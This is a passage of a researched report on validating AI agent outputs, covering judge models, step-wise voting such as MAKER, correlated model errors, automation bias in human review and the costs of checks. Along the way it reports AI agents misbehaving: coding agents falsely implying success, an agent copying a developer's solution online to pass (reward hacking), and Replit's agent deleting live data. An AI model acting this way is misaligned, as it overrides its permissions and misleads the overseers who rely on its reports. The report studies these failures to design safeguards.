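The wording of a request can also push a judge towards a verdict. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work and told it they were concerned about one result. It agreed in less than four minutes. Agreement with a leading question is weak evidence by itself, but the model also named the equation and the lines of code, so the researchers could trace the mismatch themselves. A judge is more useful for finding possible errors that someone can confirm than for giving a final verdict.

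*SWE Atlas* limits the judge's role in a similar way. A model judges whether the agent's tests cover everything they should, which no simple program can do. The tests must also fail on the broken code, so a lenient judge can't pass useless tests on its own.

### Checking their own finished work

Having a model review its own work takes the fewest resources. The model has all the context, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. For example, self-verification did little to help the small Qwen model on questions about common misconceptions.

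An agent's report on its own work can be misleading even when the agent has noticed a problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched recorded sessions for cases where a coding agent gave a false impression of success after mistakes the user would have wanted to know about. Such cases were rare, but agents now write so much code that a low rate still produces many incidents. Having the agent rerun the tests and save the results is safer than asking it whether they passed.

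### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also learn to satisfy a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Training that rewards any passing result makes this more likely. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the human developer's solution online several times, and METR excluded those runs. When METR measures time horizons, it looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs, so even scores from automatic tests depend partly on human work.

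Unlimited retries can weaken a check even if the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose the refund agent gets every group booking wrong, but in a different way each time, and the check has an independent 80% chance of catching each wrong answer. A single attempt gets through 20% of the time. If the harness lets the agent try up to ten times, the chance that a wrong refund eventually passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, while the airline still believes that its check catches four errors in five.

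A limit of two or three attempts, after which the case goes to a clerk, keeps this from happening. So does a final check whose results the agent never sees. METR hid the developers' tests from its agent because an agent can't easily write code to fit tests it hasn't read.

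## Can splitting a task and voting on each step make a long chain reliable?

With 99% step accuracy and independent errors, a 500-step task succeeds about once in 150 attempts, so even a perfect check on the finished work would reject nearly every attempt. An alternative is to correct errors at each step, before the next step builds on them. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that did this for more than a million steps. Cognizant, an IT company, built MAKER with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin.

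### How MAKER works

MAKER's task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and nothing else from earlier in the run. The model returns one move and the new position, and both go into the next prompt.

A program discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then asks the model again. Long answers are a sign of confusion, and those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, contradicted itself about the rules and reached the length limit.

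The remaining answers count as votes. MAKER keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the million-step run, k was 3, so the run needed at least 3.1 million accepted answers. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. The developers estimated it would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered, including o3-mini, which made fewer errors. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

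### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and a single wrong answer otherwise. If the right answer wins by k votes after w wrong ones, that particular sequence of votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The first is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image, this ratio is also the odds that the right answer wins the vote, so

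chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong answer on about one step in 970,000. Over 1,048,575 steps, that leaves a 34% chance of a perfect run. Raising k to 4 increases the chance to 99%. MAKER could use k = 3 because its model was more accurate than p = 0.99. With p = 0.999, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so the task can be 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead, k, therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A 90% chance of a perfect run requires a k of 2 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion.

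The average number of votes per step is about k / (2p − 1), which is barely more than k when p is 0.99. At p = 0.6, a 90% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle would take a lead of 40 and about 200 votes per step. When p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a lead of 3 picks the right answer 23% of the time and a lead of 10 only 2% of the time.

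The limit of one half applies when there are only two answers. If the wrong votes are scattered over many answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that a simple vote works as long as the right answer is more likely than every wrong one by some margin γ. For n steps, A possible answers and a tolerated failure rate δ, it is enough to take

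2 ln(An / δ) / γ²

samples per step. With ten possible answers, a 5% failure rate and a margin of 0.3, this comes to about 270 samples for 1,000 steps and 425 for a million. If the margin shrinks to 0.1, the 1,000-step task needs about 2,400. These numbers are upper limits, but they show that a close contest between answers costs far more than a long task.

Splitting the task makes the vote possible. If one call made 500 moves at 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of its answers would be entirely right. Two wrong answers would seldom match, so there would be no majority.

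### Why the puzzle suited the method

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually favourable to MAKER. The prompt supplied a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Cognizant acknowledges this and names planning and idea generation as the next step. Each move also has exactly one right answer, so a program can compare two answers character by character.

The evidence that errors were independent is weaker. In a trial, the developers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. But at one error per thousand steps, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if every error had a 10% chance of recurring, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no repeats.

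Some mistakes recurred during the full run. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, while most steps needed only three. The list of disks on one peg ran from disk 14 at the bottom to disk 2 at the top. Several calls read the list in reverse and tried to put disk 13 on that peg, but the right answer still won the vote. Before the developers discarded long and malformed answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than independent errors would produce.

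### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places along a row. The puzzle takes far fewer moves than the 20-disk tower, and the prompt again supplied the strategy. The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved it.

| | 11 pieces a side (143 moves) | 12 pieces (168 moves) | 13 pieces (195 moves) | Tokens per attempt, 13 pieces |
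|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 million |
| With voting, k = 3 | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

Voting failed because o4-mini's errors were concentrated in a few moves. It was almost always right on most moves, but on some it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped one piece from a long row of identical ones. More votes can't fix a move that the model usually gets wrong. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, its error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to 12 disks. That fits Raju and Netrapalli's finding that errors on a version of that puzzle look like an accumulation of small random ones.

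LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, gives the model back some context. If the first votes on a move all agree, LEAD accepts the answer. Otherwise it asks the model for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and takes a vote on the disputed move across those sequences. In one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

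Unanimous votes can still be wrong. On the 17-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2's first 17 votes agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of votes to 70. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles, using about 43 million tokens for each attempt at the 323 moves.

Looking ahead also helps only if the steps that follow a mistake look wrong. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* constructs a task in which they look exactly like the steps on the right path. The refund agent's misread ticket is a case like this, since every voter who sees only the mistaken record will agree on $400.

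### Do different models make different mistakes?

Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group of voters might do better than one model sampled repeatedly. Evidence from multiple-choice questions is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. In one set of 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

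The pattern persists in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of that shortfall comes from giving weaker models an equal vote, but most of their errors should have cancelled out if they had been independent.

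*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) traced models' agreement on "wrong" answers partly to flaws in the test. It examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed, and on one of them, all 37 chose the same answer.

Zinner (2026) argues in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* that most shared failures reflect hard questions. Across 27,842 questions, models failed together much more often than chance would predict. After a statistical adjustment for each question's difficulty, the typical correlation between two models' failures was close to zero. A new test of ten models found a small positive correlation, and knowing which company made a model barely helped predict which others it failed with. These results count against the idea that all models share the same hidden flaws, but a vote still fails when most voters are wrong together, whether the cause is a shared flaw or a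 hard question.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect of shared errors with a simple model in which voters usually err independently, but occasionally a shared failure makes most of them err at once. If nine voters are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 30,000 votes. Now suppose that something, such as an ambiguous fare rule, misleads all the voters in 1% of cases, and each is then wrong 90% of the time. A single voter's error rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%, but the majority's rises to 1%, about 300 times what it was. Over 100 steps, the chance of a perfect run falls from 99.7% to 36%, and adding more voters would not help.

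### When nobody supplies the steps

MAKER's developers made a first attempt at tasks without a ready-made plan in a small experiment on multiplication. The model proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones in some calls and voted on the proposals in others, and the system repeated this until the parts were small enough to solve. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is much easier than planning a research project, because multiplication has many correct splits and each part still has one right answer.

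*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to invoices, customer-support tickets and contracts. A planner breaks each job into small actions. For each action, the system makes five calls to small models, or up to 13 if they disagree. Patel and colleagues, whose company, Lyzr, sells AI agents, report that this cut errors from 5% of actions to 3.4 per million.

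Their own measurements make that figure hard to believe. They found that errors had a correlation of 0.42 between calls to the same model, 0.18 when they varied the temperature and 0.08 between different families of model. They also give a formula for the error rate that remains when errors are correlated:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent vote) + ρ × p

where ρ is the correlation and p is the error rate of a single call. At ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported rate. The paper says that voting can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. By the same formula, 13 voters could meet the 3.4 target only if the correlation were below about 0.00005. And by the rule of three, showing such a low error rate in tests would take almost 900,000 actions without a single error.

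Two other weaknesses would matter to an airline. The system makes its plan once, with no vote, so if the planner omits the identity check in 5% of refunds, perfect voting on the remaining steps still leaves those 5% wrong. The system also uses text similarity to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. That works for "$5M" and "$5,000,000", but two messages that differ only in promising $350 or $400 may also look very similar. An airline should compare the amounts directly, and it should hold the vote before it pays anything, since five calls that each issue a refund would pay the passenger five times.

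### Voting, one final check or a better model

How voting compares with a final check depends mainly on task length. The table assumes 99% accuracy on each step and independent errors. In the last column, the agent repeats the whole task until a perfect check accepts the result.

| Steps | Success without voting | Success with a lead of 2 at each step | Calls with voting | Calls with a final check |
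|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99.8% | 41 | 24 |
| 100 | 37% | 99.0% | 204 | 273 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% | 1,020 | 76,000 |

For a five-step refund, a good final check, if one exists, is better value than voting on each step. Voting makes more sense for tasks with hundreds of steps, where repeating the whole task is impractical and voting costs only about twice as much as a single run.

The other alternative to voting is a stronger model. It would need 99.99% step accuracy to match voting with a lead of 2, and would then be cheaper if it cost less than twice as much per step. It may also solve the hard steps on which voting fails. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved every 13-piece puzzle using 5.2 million tokens per attempt, while o4-mini used 7.0 million and solved 76%. MAKER's developers found the opposite for the Tower of Hanoi, where the small model was accurate enough on every step and a reasoning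 model would only have increased the cost.

When the rules for a step are known, an ordinary program can often replace the vote. The repeated mistake at step 10,241 put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which the rules forbid. A single line of code could have rejected the move.

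## How much does human review catch?

Code cannot check the output of many steps, so organisations ask a person to review it. Like any other check, a human reviewer catches some of the wrong outputs and rejects some of the good ones, and an organisation can measure how often each happens.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults ranging from misleading comments to logic errors in 12 short programs, then asked 29 developers to review the programs. Without AI help, the developers found a median of 50% of the faults per review. If a clerk also caught half the errors of an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong, more than 5% of the refunds the clerk approved would still be wrong.

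### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard information that contradicts it. It can lead to errors of commission or omission, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A clerk makes an error of commission by approving a $400 refund that an agent recommended, although the booking on the screen shows the ticket isn't flexible. The clerk makes an error of omission by forgetting to ask who sent the request because the agent didn't raise it.

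In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A clerk with other work has little reason to closely check an agent that is almost always right. When errors are rare, the clerk also gets little feedback on whether they are catching them. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the clerk checks 100 a day, a day with no errors found may mean that there were none or that the clerk missed them.

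*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, the experiment can't show how people behave when errors are rare.

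Silent errors are also harder to review than visible ones, because nothing shows the reviewer where to look. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

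Physicians who received correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. These scores average all six cases, but only three had faulty recommendations. If those three account for the whole loss, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline without advice.

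Some studies report much smaller effects, partly because of how they count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue images, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which tested a specialised image model, pathologists did the same in 12 of 5,264 cases, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases, so it led pathologists into new mistakes in about 10% of the cases it got wrong.

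There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not the chatbot had assisted the consultation. This suggests the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

### Do people and models do better together?

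In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources, and could change their initial answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

That is a large improvement, but the paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all of its answers. The table, calculated from those counts, shows where the physicians went wrong.

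| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians caught 34% of CORA's errors but rejected 10% of its correct answers in favour of wrong ones. Because most of CORA's answers were correct, the physicians added more errors (67) than they removed (31).

The physicians' own knowledge limited the errors they could catch. When their first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept theirs 65% of the time. In the 44 decisions where both were wrong at first, no physician ended with the right answer. A reviewer who couldn't have done the task is therefore a poor check on it. However, these were exam-style questions, and a physician with a real patient could examine the patient or order a test.

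Trials of diagnosis give similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did improve physicians' performance, but physicians with AI still didn't reliably outperform AI alone.

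### Reviewing code and documents

Tufano and colleagues also tested whether an AI's comments help reviewers by giving some developers a review written by GPT-4 as a starting point. These reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers' final reviews contained a median of only 50%. The developers mostly focused on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, and the extra problems they reported were mainly minor. A current model would probably list more of the faults than GPT-4 did, but a reviewer could still overlook any it missed.

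In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as the work of an AI or a person had no statistically supported effect.

Labelling code as AI-generated can make people look at it for longer without reviewing it more thoroughly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The experiment didn't measure how many faults they found. In an earlier laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, however, telling participants that a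 model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved their repairs, according to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026).

Reviewers' decisions can also be biased by who they think wrote the code. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two fixes for a security flaw. Models had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one. Some participants switched to that fix, and a few admitted that its supposed author was the reason. Participants also preferred fixes with clear explanations, which is reasonable, but a model can also explain a wrong fix clearly.

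Human reviewers often read a document without checking the work behind it. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One scientist said an AI reviewer had found a fault in a paper's code that could invalidate its core data, and that a human reviewer would not have opened the code. Another scientist checked an AI's criticism by asking Claude Code, so the human assessment also depended on a model.

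### What review costs

An agent saves time only if its work is quick enough to check. Suppose a task takes a person W minutes, a review takes R minutes, and the reviewer has to redo a share s of the outputs. The average time per task is then R + sW, which is shorter than doing everything by hand only if

R < (1 − s)W

If a refund takes a clerk ten minutes by hand, and the clerk has to redo one in five of the model's refunds, using the model saves time only if each review takes less than eight minutes. This doesn't account for the harm from any errors the clerk misses.

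Even accurate help may not shorten a review. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a list of every planted fault, presented as AI output. Their reviews took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for reviews from scratch, because developers still had to understand and confirm each comment. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that the list saved time.

Checking has become a bottleneck in science as well. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to verify AI output. As AI made some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moved to later ones.

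The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. In *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, Dubach recounts that experienced developers in METR's early-2025 trial took 19% longer with AI while believing they were faster. Those tools are long out of date, but timing people is still safer than asking them for estimates.

Agents can produce more work without adding reviewers. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as

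R / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is already taken up. With five-minute reviews, a case takes 25 minutes on average when the clerk is busy 80% of the time and 100 minutes at 95%. If the agent then produces a quarter more work than it did at 80%, the clerk has no spare time at all and the queue keeps growing.

Software teams seem to be running into this limit. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports March 2026 data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31%. These figures come from a vendor, and other changes in the teams may have contributed to the increases. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found a more modest effect, with 11.8% more rounds of review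 for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they know the subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A company that uses an agent because it has no specialist may have nobody who can review the result.

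### Designs that help

If reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the agent's, the agent's answer can't influence theirs. Tufano and colleagues recommend adding AI comments only after a manual review, because developers who started without them commented on a wider range of lines. Chanda and colleagues used this order but had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so their results don't show how much the order helped. In the 2026 trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, using AI as either a first or a second opinion beat using conventional resources. Answering first takes almost as long as doing the task, so an airline could do it for only some refunds.

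Reviewing only what changed takes much less time than rereading everything. Someone rereading a whole ledger could easily miss one altered amount, but a program can list every line that differs from the original. Reviewers also tend to be more effective on small code changes than on large ones. However, a list of changes can't show a change that the agent should have made but didn't.

Evidence beside each claim is useful only if it supports the claim. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer. The numbers are small and the citations weren't randomly assigned, but the gap is wide. For a refund, a program could copy the ticket type directly from the booking and display it beside the amount, so that the clerk doesn't have to rely on evidence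 the agent selected.

A warning can direct attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. If all three models missed an error, the light could reassure a physician who would otherwise have been suspicious.

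Planting known errors, as testers do with automatic checks, also measures how well a reviewer catches them. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a clerk catches 48 of 60 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 88%. The system must remove any planted errors the clerk approved before money moves. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the physician trials used them only to measure performance and didn't test this.

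Random audits measure what gets past the reviewer. Suppose a clerk stops 80 wrong refunds and approves 900 others. A second person picks 300 of the approved refunds at random, checks each one closely, starting from the passenger's message and the booking, and finds six wrong. That suggests about 18 errors among the 900, so the clerk caught roughly 80 of 98, or 82%. An audit can find kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant as a test, but it misses any that the auditor can't recognise either.

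### When review is only a formality

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of agents' code is a dead end. It says reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests because examining it properly takes too much effort. As agents write more code, the review queue either delays work or pushes reviewers to approve faster. The paper concludes that coding agents already serve the purposes of review at least as well as people do.

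The evidence supports part of this. Physicians reviewing CORA's work added more errors than they removed, and Faros AI's figures suggest that some teams have stopped reviewing part of their code. But replacing the reviewer with another model brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Human review can also catch a great deal under better conditions. The maintainers in METR's study, who knew the projects and had been assigned to review the patches, would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests.

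A reviewer also needs the power to refuse. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they were still unsure about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Khojah and colleagues found that reviewers' behaviour can differ from their stated intentions. A clerk whose manager counts approvals per hour may know that a refund looks odd and approve it anyway. An airline that keeps a clerk in the process, by choice or because the law requires human oversight, can test whether the review works by planting errors in the clerk's normal workload and counting how many the clerk stops.

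## When should validation be required before use?

An airline that knows how often its agent gets a refund wrong, and how many of those errors a clerk catches, can work out when the clerk's time is well spent. As before, e is the share of outputs that are wrong and d the share of those that a check catches. Let L be the loss when a wrong output gets through, and c the cost of one check. On average, checking an output pays when

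e × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a $15 check catches 80% of the wrong ones. The check saves money on average if a wrong output costs more than $15 / (0.02 × 0.8), or about $940. It averts an average loss of $80 per output if a wrong output costs $5,000, but only 80 cents if a wrong output costs $50.

L is only the loss that the check can prevent. For a $400 refund that should have been $350, L is $50, or less if the airline could recover some of it later. False alarms also cost money. If the check stops 5% of good refunds and each costs $20 to sort out, false alarms add about $1 per refund to the cost of the check.

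With a confidence score, the airline can check only the refunds most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 refunds, 86 of the 100 errors were among the 300 refunds flagged as doubtful, and 14 were among the other 700. At the same $15 per check, checking a doubtful refund saves money on average if an error would cost the airline more than about $65. For the other refunds, that threshold is about $940.

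### Which error rate to use

The error rate observed in testing can be too far below the true rate to use in this rule. If an agent passes 100 tests without a failure, its observed error rate is zero, and the rule would never justify a check. But by the rule of three, its true rate could still be 3%. If a wrong output costs $1,000 and a $15 check catches 80% of errors, the check could save $24 on average, so the airline should keep checking. After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound falls to 1% and the check saves at most $8 on average, so the clerk no longer needs to read every refund.

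Most agents have a true error rate below their upper bound, so an airline that uses the bound will pay for some unnecessary checks. The checks are still useful, because each refund that the clerk checks properly is also a new test case.

A check can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. If a wrong output costs $500,000, the $15 check prevents an average of $8,000 in losses per output, but the errors it misses still cost an average of $2,000. The airline would need a better check or would have to make such decisions without the agent.

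### Where averages mislead

The average loss is a poor guide to whether validation is needed when a single failure could be ruinous. Suppose a mistake could destroy records worth $10 million. If that happens once in a million runs, the average loss is $10 per run, and a $15 check costs more than it saves. If it happens once in 10,000 runs, the average loss is $1,000 per run, and the check is worthwhile. It would take about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out the higher rate, and about three million to confirm the lower one.

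When a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure, it is safer to make the failure impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to delete live records. Rabanser and colleagues likewise impose a hard constraint against any decline in their safety scores.

The loss may also fall on someone who never accepted the risk. An agent that refunds $300 instead of $350 saves the airline $50 if the passenger doesn't notice, so an airline that counted only its own losses would have no reason to look for such errors. L therefore has to include everyone's losses. Even then, a patient injured by a wrong drug gains nothing from the time saved on other patients, which is a good reason to set a limit on severe harm as well as counting it in L.

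One fault can affect thousands of cases, because every copy of an agent runs on the same model. Suppose an update makes the agent overpay one refund in 20 by $50. At 5,000 refunds a day, the airline loses $12,500 a day until someone notices. Under the rule for single outputs, the airline would check none of these refunds. Checking all of them would cost $75,000 a day, but a random sample of 60 would cost $900 and have a 95% chance of including at least one overpayment.

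### Before the irreversible step

A check has to come before the first step that nobody can undo, which for a refund is usually the payment. It should also come as late as possible before that step, because the agent can introduce errors into work that has already passed. For example, if a clerk approves a $350 refund before the agent writes the payment instruction, the agent can still write $400. The payment system should carry out exactly what the clerk approved and require a new approval if anything has changed.

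Earlier checks can save work. For example, confirming the ticket type before the agent applies the policy takes little effort and prevents a wasted calculation if the type is wrong. The final amount still needs its own check.

Organisations can often postpone the irreversible step. An airline that holds refunds overnight gives its clerk several hours to stop an incorrect one, and a company that keeps deleted files for 30 days can reverse most deletions. These delays may cost less than a more accurate agent.

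### Four cases

The table applies these principles to four kinds of work. It sets out what would be sensible, and the law may require more.

| | System validation | Output check | What the agent may do alone | Last point for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft memo | A few past memos, judged by someone who knows the subject | The person responsible reads it and opens its sources | Write drafts | Before sending |
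| Code change with tests | Past issues from the same project | Tests the agent can't edit, then a maintainer's review | Edit a separate copy of the code | Before release, or before any change to live data |
| Unattended refund | At least 300 varied past refunds, plus extra group bookings | A program recomputes every amount, and a clerk reads large or doubtful cases | Pay up to a fixed cap and daily total | Before payment |
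| Medication order | Hundreds or thousands of cases for each group of drugs | Fixed rules on allergies, interactions and doses, then a clinician | Propose an order | Before the pharmacy dispenses it |

A memo needs little validation while it stays a draft. Suppose one draft in five has an error that would waste $50 of a colleague's time, and a $15 review catches half of these errors. The review saves an average of $5 per draft, which is less than it costs. If the memo goes to a court, where the same error might cost $5,000, the review saves an average of $500 and is worth doing. Someone might forward an unchecked draft, so the file should be clearly marked as unchecked, and the agent shouldn't be able to send it.

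Automatic tests for code take little effort to run, but maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, so a maintainer should read each change before it goes into the project. The team can then release it to a small share of users and keep the old version ready to restore. Restoring old code doesn't restore deleted data, so changes to a live database need a backup and separate approval. An agent without the database password can't delete that data as Replit's agent did, however it interprets its instructions.

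A program that looks up the ticket type and recomputes a refund might cost a cent per case. If it also catches 80% of errors, it saves money whenever a mistake costs more than about 63 cents, so it should run on every refund. The clerk's $15 check saves money only when a mistake costs more than about $940, or about $65 for refunds that the confidence score marks as doubtful. A cap on each payment limits the damage from a single error, and a cap on the daily total does the same for a fault that affects many refunds.

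A medication order needs a clinician's approval even if the average harm looks small, because nobody can take back a swallowed dose and a few errors could be fatal. Programs should screen the order first, since they are better than a tired clinician at checking a long list of drug interactions. An agent might eventually issue some low-risk prescriptions alone, but only with evidence for each group of drugs, because its record with skin creams is little evidence of how it handles blood thinners.

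Utah, which lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, follows the same principle. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state is less willing to allow a test when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. Utah has excluded controlled substances and emergency care from its prescribing pilots.

### Releasing an agent in stages

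Few organisations can collect enough evidence before launch to let an agent act alone. They can collect more during a staged release, while people still guard against errors. The agent might first propose decisions that nobody acts on, while staff do the work as usual and compare the results. Next, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Then the agent acts alone and a person reviews every case afterwards. Finally, the person reviews only a sample.

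Moving from approval before use to review afterwards is the riskiest change, because the reviewer can no longer stop an error, only limit its consequences. The organisation should decide beforehand how many cases each stage needs and which results would move the agent forward or back a stage. Otherwise it will be tempted to advance the agent as soon as the results happen to look good.

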